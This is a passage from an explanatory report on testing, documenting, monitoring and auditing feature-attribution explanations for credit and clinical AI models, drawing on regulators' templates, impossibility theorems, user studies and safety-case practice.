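AESIA's (2025) guide to technical documentation follows the order of Annex IV and lists what a provider should write under each point. Under the guide, test records need at least the date, the versions of the data and the system, the results and the signatures of those responsible. The lender's two scores would fit under results, but the list does not include the explanation method, background data or seed. AESIA also tells providers to report the metric for any technical measure that has one, which supports the view that the Act's requirement for metrics extends beyond accuracy.

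AESIA illustrates the entry on the relevance of parameters with an insulin pump. The provider states that blood pressure, pulse and blood sugar are the most significant parameters and that it left out blood oxygen because that is hard to measure. The example treats parameters as input factors. It gives the designers' reasons for choosing the inputs but no measurement of how the model uses them. The example pump runs on a recurrent neural network, although AESIA's transparency guide rules out neural networks for an insulin pump.

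The ICO's *Documentation* is a checklist for organisations that have to explain AI-assisted decisions to the people affected. Its section "Tools for extracting an explanation" covers the local and global techniques used, how the organisation will combine them, who makes sure that readers can follow the explanations, and how staff will turn them into plain language. An organisation could complete this section without testing any explanations. A later section covers how staff will learn about the limitations and uncertainty of the explanation tools, and somebody has to measure that uncertainty before reporting it. The checklist includes test results for the model but not for the explanations.

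Only Singapore's template, the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit Summary Report* (2023), contains an explanation result. The template is a sample report on a mock credit model. A bar chart ranks eight features by the size of their SHAP values, with a note that they contribute 100 per cent towards the predictions. That would be true of any model if the chart included all its inputs. The chart does not give the direction of any effect, the background data, the seed, the software version or the uncertainty.

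Race and gender are among the eight features. The advice beside the chart covers only whether to share the factors with stakeholders or group them into broader categories, and the report's fairness test covers gender but not race. The model's accuracy was 50 per cent, no better than chance, so the chart ranks what influenced a model that had learned nothing useful. The summary page nevertheless counts all three technical tests as "successfully run", including one in which accuracy fell to 26 per cent when the software altered the inputs. The figures come from a mock model, but a company that copied the format would need to record separately whether a test ran and whether the model passed.

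The fourth template is the example model card in the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). The FDA does not require a card and warns against treating the example as a template. The completed card for an imaginary heart-screening model gives a sensitivity of 84 per cent, with an interval from 82.9 to 85, but has no field for explanation results. The nearest item is "Human Factors and Usability testing was conducted and documentation was provided", which is as uninformative as the weak SHAP entry. The card is a public summary for non-technical readers, so the full submission would contain more. The card may also change, because the guidance was still a draft in October 2026. That month, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising it was one of the agency's top priorities for the next 12 months.

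| Template | Where explanation results could go | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|
| AESIA | Test records and metrics, with related entries on parameters and oversight | Method, settings, background data, seed, uncertainty |
| ICO | Explanation tools and explanation delivery | Tests of the explanations |
| AI Verify | A chart of feature importance | Direction, settings, background data, uncertainty, any pass mark |
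| FDA example card | No dedicated field; usability testing is closest | Explanation method and results |

None of these formats has room for the lender's whole entry, so the lender can keep it as a separate document and cite its number, EXP-02, wherever a template mentions explanations. UK banks also need a line in their model inventory, which the Prudential Regulation Authority expects to list validation findings, unfinished repairs, the validators' names and the date of the last validation.

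### When to run the tests again

The lender's entry is valid only for version 3.2, so the lender has to decide which later changes require new tests. OSFI expects approval before a model change goes live and leaves institutions to define when a self-learning model has materially changed. The Prudential Regulation Authority also expects firms to write their own criteria for material changes. Criteria based only on accuracy would miss a retrained model with the same accuracy but different reasons for its decisions.

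The lender can avoid this by keeping a fixed set of 200 applicants and explaining them before and after each change. With the same background data, TreeSHAP gives the same attributions every time, so any difference comes from the change. The lender could treat a change as material if it alters the main reason for more than, say, 5 per cent of these applicants.

| Change | What to rerun |
|---|---|
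| Retraining, even on the same data | Faithfulness, stability and the experts' check on the direction of effects |
| New or redefined feature | All of the above, the checks for leakage and proxies, and comprehension if the display changes |
| New version of the explanation software | Known-answer tests and the fixed set of applicants |
| New background data | Stability, and a sample of refusal letters |
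| New cut-off for refusal | Counterfactuals, and the separate results for refused applicants |
| New display or letter | Comprehension |

Changing the cut-off leaves the attributions as they were, unless the lender takes its background data from applicants near the pass mark.

AESIA recommends an update sheet for each change, with the date, the new version, the reason and a comparison of test results before and after. In its example, a provider installs new software libraries to speed up a system that recommends employees for promotion. The sheet lists the libraries and adds a test of processing time, but it includes nothing about explanations. New libraries can also change what the explanation software calculates, so the lender's sheet for such an update should include results for the fixed set.

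Medical device makers can agree on some changes with the regulator in advance. The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), explains how. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that a manufacturer with a predetermined change control plan can update its AI software without a new application for each change the plan covers. If the device shows doctors the reasons for a score, the manufacturer could include the explanation tests and their thresholds in the plan.

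### Tracking attributions after release

Attributions can shift even if nobody changes the model, because the applicants or their data change. The lender can count how often each feature is the main reason for a refusal and compare this with the figures from validation:

| Main reason | At validation | Six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 55% | 42% |
| Debt ratio | 35% | 48% |
| Account age | 10% | 10% |

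With 400 refusals a month, the share attributed to late payments would normally vary by about 5 percentage points either way, so a fall of 13 points is too large to be chance. The validator first reruns the fixed set of applicants. If their attributions match the stored ones, the model and the explanation software haven't changed, and the cause must be in the new applications. Applicants may really be borrowing more, or a data supplier may have started to count rent as debt.

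For this comparison, the background data must stay the same. If the lender replaced them every month with recent applicants, the average debt ratio in the background would rise along with that of the applicants being assessed, and much of the shift would disappear from the figures.

Attributions are available on the day of the decision, whereas defaults can take a year to appear, so a shift in attributions can give an early warning of faulty data. Steady attributions are much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. A model that hasn't been retrained will treat debt as it did before, even if a recession has made debt riskier, so the lender still needs to compare predictions with outcomes.

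These checks can fit within supervisors' general monitoring rules. Torys' *OSFI updates and expands scope of Guideline E-23* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists breach thresholds, contingency plans and escalation procedures among the items Canadian institutions should document. The lender could set a threshold of 10 points for any main reason and name the person who investigates a breach. The AI Verify checklist also includes flagging and reconsidering decisions made while a system was below its threshold. If rent did inflate the debt ratios, the lender may owe some applicants a new decision as well as a corrected letter.

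### Keeping enough to explain one decision

An applicant may dispute a refusal long after the lender has replaced the model. To explain that decision, the lender needs to have kept:

- the values that went into the model, after any cleaning or conversion, as they stood that day;
- the model file and the software needed to run it;
- the explanation settings and the background data;
- the score, the attributions and the letter;
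- what the loan officer did with the recommendation, and why.

The stored attributions show what the lender told the applicant, but checking whether it was true also requires the other files. The ICO advises organisations to track every model update so that they can explain how a particular version reached a decision and why a later version might decide differently. AI Verify's checks cover linking each output to the model and source code that produced it, and logging whether a person accepted the recommendation.

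Legal retention periods don't guarantee that all of this will be kept. Under Article 18 of the EU AI Act, a provider must keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, but the article does not list the model file or the background data. The period starts at the release rather than the decision, so if a system refuses someone in its ninth year, the provider may discard the documentation a year later. OSFI expects institutions to keep retired models and their documentation for a defined period, as a benchmark or a fallback, and institutions can also use these copies to explain old decisions.

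Background data are real people's records, and data protection law limits how long the lender can keep them. The lender needs only three numbers for each of the 1,000 people, so it can delete their names and account numbers.

Archives can become unusable without anyone noticing. In one of AESIA's examples, a provider leaves the access details for its backups with a notary for ten years. This protects against lost passwords but not against software that no longer runs. Once a year, the validator should pick a few old refusals and reproduce their scores and reasons using only the archive.

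### Models the lender did not build

If the lender buys its credit model, it may not receive the code, training data or method. The Federal Reserve acknowledges this in SR 26-2 but says the guidance's principles still apply, including the need to understand a vendor model's conceptual soundness, design and development data. The lender may use outside parties to validate the model. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects firms to satisfy themselves that a vendor's model meets their own validation standards, to check that the vendor's data and assumptions are relevant, and to monitor the model against their own outcomes.

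A lender that can send altered applications to the model can still run most of the explanation tests, but they may need too many queries. For 200 applicants, three features and 100 replacement values per feature, the removal test needs about 60,000 queries. For the same applicants and features, the stability retest could need 3.2 million queries with 1,000 background cases in each run. At one cent per query, the removal test would cost about $600 and the stability retest about $32,000.

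Some vendors calculate a score from their own files, so the lender cannot change the inputs. The lender can instead ask the vendor to run the lender's test plan on cases the lender chooses, with an independent reviewer present. Without such a test, the lender can compare the scores with later defaults and look for reasons that contradict an applicant's file, but it cannot establish that the reasons are faithful.

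The lender has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract. It should ask for:

- a test environment that accepts altered inputs, with enough queries for the planned tests;
- the explanation method, its settings and a description of the background data;
- the vendor's own explanation results, with the same fields as the lender's entries, including failures;
- notice of every update, and access to the old version until the lender has tested the new one;
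- the ability to reproduce past scores and reasons for as long as applicants can dispute them;
- the names of any other companies' models that feed into the product.

The request for notice matters most in Canada, where OSFI allows no grace period for validating vendors' updates. OSFI also expects a review to include any feeder models, such as another company's program that categorizes an applicant's bank transactions. Torys warns that many AI suppliers may not yet have the governance, validation and reporting capabilities that E-23 calls for.

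If a vendor refuses to disclose information, the record should describe the gap as precisely as it would a test result. Suppose the vendor supplies a main reason with each score but won't disclose how it chooses that reason. The entry gives the dates of the request and the refusal, then describes the substitute test. The lender removed each factor in turn for 200 applicants, and the vendor's reason matched the factor with the largest effect in 171 cases. Until the lender knows why the other 29 differ, it takes the reasons in its letters from its own test. To keep a temporary exception from becoming permanent, a named executive accepts the remaining risk only until 31 March 2027, when the lender must close the gap, renew the acceptance with new evidence or stop using the model.

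The language model that rates income stability from bank statements is harder to archive. The vendor may change or withdraw the model, and even the same version can write a different note when given the same statements. The lender may therefore be unable to reproduce the note that the loan officer read, so it has to store that note and the statements as well as the prompt and the version name.

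## How much assurance explanations can give

An auditor who can rerun every explanation test still has to decide how much assurance a pass gives. For some questions about a model, there are mathematical limits on what even a carefully calculated attribution can reveal.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

People often read an attribution as a guide to what would happen if one feature changed. A loan officer who sees that the debt ratio added 0.24 to an applicant's estimated risk may conclude that a little less debt would lower it. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, show that this conclusion can be no better than a guess. Their result covers attribution methods with two properties:

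- **Completeness.** The attributions add up to the prediction minus the average, as Shapley values do.
- **Linearity.** If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each attribution depends only on that feature's own function.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both. An invented example shows the problem with two models whose only input is debt ratio. The two models give matching outputs for the applicant, whose ratio is 45 per cent, and for the background applicants, whose ratios are all below 30 per cent.

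| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate for background applicants | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Estimate at a debt ratio of 44% | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Estimate at 45% (the applicant) | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Estimate at 46% | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Attribution to the debt ratio | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Completeness requires both attributions to be 0.34 − 0.10 = 0.24. Paying off a little debt lowers the estimate in model A but raises it in model B, and nobody can tell from the attribution which model they have.

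The general theorem assumes that some of the background data lie outside the range of values in question, as they do here. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with straight-line behaviour outside it, which neural networks of moderate size can do.

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's conclusion as a choice between two hypotheses, such as "the estimate rises with debt" and "the estimate falls with debt". Specificity is the chance of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of rejecting it when the second is true. Both refer to the worst case among all the models that fit the hypothesis. For any rule that uses only the attributions:

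specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin scores 0.5 on each, which also adds up to 1, so no way of reading the attributions has a better guarantee than that. A positive attribution doesn't imply that raising the feature raises the output, and a zero attribution doesn't imply that the model ignores the feature. The paper criticises a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival.

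The failure also occurs outside the worst case, at least for neural networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They used attributions to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients and LIME, which use only the model's behaviour near the case being explained, did much better on some tabular tasks, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

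### Testing the model directly

Someone who wants to know what happens when a feature changes can change it and run the model. Suppose the output can't change faster than L times the change in the input. The tester tries n random values within a distance δ and looks for a change in output of at least ε. The test raises no false alarms, and its sensitivity is:

sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs give a sensitivity of 92 per cent. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that ten pixels where a watermark appears on an X-ray would require about 20,000 runs for a sensitivity above 90 per cent.

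The formula doesn't apply to the lender's boosted trees because their output changes in jumps. These jumps occur only at known thresholds, so running the model once between each pair of neighbouring thresholds shows exactly how the estimate varies with the debt ratio.

A validator can't try every combination of 50,000 pixels, so direct testing needs a specific question. Attributions can still suggest what to test, as the heat maps did with the scanner tag.

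The theorem also mostly doesn't affect the lender's refusal letters. A letter that gives late payments as the main reason compares the applicant with a reference group. SHAP measures that comparison, and the removal test checks it. The theorem does apply if an officer uses the same figures to tell the applicant what a small change would achieve, so the officer should base that advice on a new run of the model.

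### When an explanation carries information

Bilodeau and colleagues assume rich models, which suggests that explanations might work better for simple ones. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) make this precise. They start with every model that a user considers possible and keep those that match the prediction for one case. They then ask whether the explanation narrows down what the remaining models could predict for other cases. They call an explanation uninformative if it never does this on any finite sample.

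SHAP is informative for decision trees whose depth has a known limit, but not for trees of unlimited depth. A deep tree can treat every applicant differently, so an explanation of one refusal can't be used to infer how the tree will treat the next applicant. Collecting any finite number of explanations doesn't solve this. A lender whose model adds together hundreds of small trees can't rely on each tree being small, because the combined model can behave like one very deep tree.

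For an additive model, SHAP recovers each curve's exact height at the applicant's value. But if the curves can jump anywhere, that height can't be used to infer the height at nearby values, so SHAP is uninformative even for these models. A validator who has the whole graph can see the nearby values directly, which is a further argument for readable models.

Ordinary counterfactuals are uninformative for complex models too. The exception is a counterfactual guaranteed to be the smallest change that would alter the decision, because the applicant then knows that no smaller change would. Most software searches for a small change without proving that it is the smallest. The lender's model has only three inputs, so the lender could search exhaustively and give that guarantee.

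Günther and colleagues still accept explanations as aids to debugging and exploration, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little harm. For high-stakes uses, they recommend adding information about how simple or stable the model is. For example, a lender that had checked the whole range could write to an applicant that the model would have approved the application at any debt ratio between 15 and 29 per cent.

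Correlated features are a separate problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. In its simulations, two features with equal effects swapped ranks about half the time, and using a different version of SHAP did not change this. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that standard attributions can fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, but proves a positive result for attributions to whole groups. This result supports grouping correlated features in refusal letters.

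### When the supplier benefits from the explanation

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) adds a conflict of interest to the mathematical obstacle described above. A developer debugging a model wants the most revealing explanation available, but a bank that has refused someone a loan would prefer one that the applicant can't use to challenge the decision.

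The conflict matters because there is often no single correct explanation against which to check the bank's. On German credit data, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. On diabetes data, a linear model and a random forest agreed on 94 per cent of predictions, yet their explanations could differ considerably for a patient on whom they agreed. The bank also chooses the explanation method, its settings and the background data, and can justify many of the options. Because it controls these choices, it can manipulate its explanations, so a favourable explanation from the bank is weak evidence.

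Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the supplied explanations and test the model directly. This is good advice for a charge of discrimination, since the examiner can compare decisions across groups without asking the bank for its reasons. It goes too far for refusal letters, because applicants are legally entitled to reasons but can't query the model to check them. Regulation B also limits those reasons to factors actually scored, which rules out many explanations that would otherwise be defensible.

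Independent access is therefore the first remedy, and the kind of access matters. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, study an auditor who receives a random sample of decisions with their explanations but can't choose the cases. They treat a local explanation as a simple rule that should hold within a region around one person. The auditor can check the rule only if other people in the sample fall within the same region. If a region covers one applicant in 100,000, a sample of 10,000 will probably contain nobody else from it. When the data has many features, the regions are often far smaller.

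Applicants who pool their letters, or a charity that collects them, therefore usually couldn't tell whether the explanations were invented. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg want a third-party auditor with access to the model itself, or even the training data. Their analysis doesn't cover SHAP, which has no such region, but checking SHAP explanations also requires access to the model. The lender's removal test works because the validator chooses which altered applications to run.

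Full access doesn't remove the supplier's discretion. Bordt and colleagues note that an examiner with the source code may still be unable to show that a particular setting was wrong. The second remedy is to agree on the method, settings and background data before anyone sees a result. The validator or regulator should have the final say, because a supplier could propose a method that favours it. The agreement should also cover how the lender will choose between equally accurate models, since that choice alone can change the reasons. The lender's signed test plan already covers much of this.

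### Do explanations help people catch errors?

Even an accurate explanation from an honest supplier may not change what its reader does. An experiment to test whether explanations help readers catch errors has to include wrong outputs and a comparison group that sees the same outputs without explanations.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, ran such an experiment with hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each clinician read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, 226 clinicians were in the group with explanations and 231 in the group without. The explanations were based on the patients' images, and some of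 the predictions came from models with a systematic bias.

Jabbour and colleagues found that predictions and explanations from a standard model raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over their baseline. Biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not mitigate the harm, although they should be most useful when predictions are biased. The clinicians were answering a survey, not treating patients, and another kind of explanation might have worked better.

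Other studies give mixed results. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found 13 studies that measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Five reported an improvement, six no effect and two a decline. The count ignores the size and quality of the studies, so it doesn't give an average effect, but it shows that a benefit can't be assumed.

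Some of the apparent benefit of explanations comes from the predictions that accompany them. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 per cent unaided, 87.7 per cent with the AI's prediction and 88.5 per cent with both the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of the studies it covered, about 16 per cent, as having a low risk of bias.

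*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports a more favourable result from a test of 76 dermatologists. Their balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 79.9 per cent with the AI's predictions alone and 82.7 per cent with explanations added. Individually, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

None of these averages measures how many wrong outputs people caught. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only correct advice, so an explanation that made people agree with everything would have scored well. There is some evidence that explanations can expose errors. Two studies in the review of clinicians' performance found that explanations of incorrect advice reduced trust in the AI. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’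 comprehension*, people without medical training read radiology reports. When both they and the AI had been wrong, seeing the explanation moved their judgement towards the correct answer.

A firm can't settle the matter from the literature, so it should run its own trial and count mistaken overrides as well as errors caught. Suppose the lender plants wrong recommendations among ordinary ones and gets these invented results:

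| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations that officers overrule | 40% | 44% |
| Correct recommendations that officers overrule | 8% | 14% |

If 50 of every 1,000 real recommendations are wrong, officers catch 22 of the errors with explanations and 20 without. They also overrule 133 correct recommendations with explanations, compared with 76 without. Explanations would therefore give the lender two more corrections but 57 more mistakes, and a report that gave only the number of errors caught would make them look helpful.

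### Performance before explanation

Results like these support *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021), which argues that current explanation methods can't reliably justify individual decisions and that rigorous validation of a model's performance should come first. Similarly, doctors prescribe some drugs because trials show that they work, even though nobody fully understands how.

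*From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, includes a checklist with similar priorities. Its seven questions cover topics such as whether researchers studied similar patients, what they compared the tool with, and what happens when the model is wrong. None is about why the model made a particular prediction.

If a hospital can afford either a study of patients' outcomes or a polished display of the model's reasons, but not both, it should pay for the study, because only the study can show whether patients do better or worse. Good explanations can't compensate for a model that misses a third of the patients it should find.

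But "performance" has to mean results in the intended use, since the pneumonia model had the best test score despite its asthma error. A trial that followed the model's advice could have revealed the error only by harming patients, whereas reading the graphs revealed it beforehand. The guide's question about how the developers defined the outcome might also have suggested a problem, but not that it involved asthma.

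Both kinds of evidence are therefore worth keeping, but for different purposes. Global explanations are most useful before a trial, when they can expose faults and show which groups of patients the trial should examine separately. The hospital then uses the performance results to decide whether to use the model. Explanations of single cases should reach doctors only if a trial shows that they help. A lender, however, has to give refused applicants reasons whether or not a trial has shown a benefit.

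### Explanations in a safety case

A safety case combines these kinds of evidence and shows what each one supports. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe its three elements in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence is a result that someone can check, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

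A good safety case also lists its defeaters, meaning anything that could weaken or invalidate a claim. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind. Unexpected turbulence higher up would be a defeater.

A hospital might claim that its repaired pneumonia model is safe enough to advise doctors on which patients to treat at home. It might argue that it has removed the known fault, that doctors will catch many of the remaining errors, and that patients do well when doctors follow the advice.

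| Supporting claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma no longer lowers a patient's predicted risk | The model's asthma graph | Another feature, such as asthma medicine, carries the same pattern |
| Doctors overrule the model when it is wrong | A trial with planted errors | Doctors are more alert in a trial than on a busy ward |
| Patients rated low-risk do well at home | Outcomes of patients treated at home under close supervision | The patients in the study were healthier than those the model will assess |

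An explanation supports only the claim about asthma. The hospital can investigate that claim's defeater by adding asthma medicine to test records and checking whether the predicted risk falls. Gohar and colleagues recommend recording how someone found each defeater, which version of the system it affects, how serious it is, what the team did about it and what risk remains. If the hospital has no outcome data for patients treated at home, the main claim fails even if every graph looks sensible.

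The same division applies to claims about other models:

| Claim | What an explanation can do | What else is necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments were a main reason for this refusal | Support it directly | A faithfulness test |
| The X-ray model relies on a scanner tag | Suggest it | A controlled test that covers the tag |
| One in five applicants with an estimate of 0.20 will default | Nothing | Later defaults |
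| The score is as accurate for recent arrivals as for others | Show which features cause a gap in scores | Default rates for both groups |
| Paying off debt would make this person a safer borrower | Show only how the model's estimate would change | Evidence on borrowers who paid off debt |

Explanations can support claims about what the model computes. Claims about patients and borrowers need data on what happened to them.

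### A proposal for the NHS

England's health service already requires safety cases for its software. The standard DCB0129 applies to manufacturers, and DCB0160 applies to the organisations that use their products. Both require a hazard log, which lists possible harms and the controls for them, and a clinical safety case, which gives the reasons the remaining risks are acceptable. Neither specifies what evidence an AI system should provide about its reasoning.

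Gigiu (2025), in *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, proposes to fill this gap without creating new documents. Gigiu, a nurse and independent researcher, adds explanation evidence at five checkpoints:

1. **Hazard identification.** Global explanations go into the hazard log if they reveal bias or a worrying dependence on one feature.
2. **Validation.** Explanations of single cases show whether the model's reasons match clinical expectations.
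3. **Clinical evaluation.** Clinicians test whether they can understand and use the explanations.
4. **Risk control.** The safety case links each hazard to the change that addressed it.
5. **Monitoring.** The manufacturer checks whether explanations drift after release.

Gigiu illustrates the scheme with a simulated model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. SHAP showed that the model gave too much weight to age and white blood cell count, and too little to lactate and breathing rate. The team in the example logged a hazard that the model might miss unusual cases, then added data and retrained the model. New SHAP results looked more balanced, and LIME explanations matched what doctors would expect. The team included both in the safety case.

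The first half of the example uses explanations well, because it turns an odd pattern into a specific hazard, missed patients. The second half is weaker because it doesn't report how many patients the model missed before and after the change. More balanced attributions don't show that the model now finds unusual cases, and an explanation that matches doctors' expectations may be plausible without being accurate. For language models, the proposal includes summaries of the chain of thought, which can omit what influenced the answer.

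Gigiu treats explanations as supporting evidence that should complement tests of performance, bias and safety, and recommends reporting how stable the explanations are. It also suggests starting with lower-risk tools, such as software that helps with clinical notes.

Nobody had tried the scheme in a live NHS setting when Gigiu published it in November 2025, and the sepsis example is its only demonstration. Gigiu proposes a pilot in the AI Airlock, a programme in which the UK's medicines regulator and the NHS test AI devices. In such a pilot, researchers could plant several hazards in a file, give it to some safety officers with explanations and to others without, and count how many hazards each group finds.
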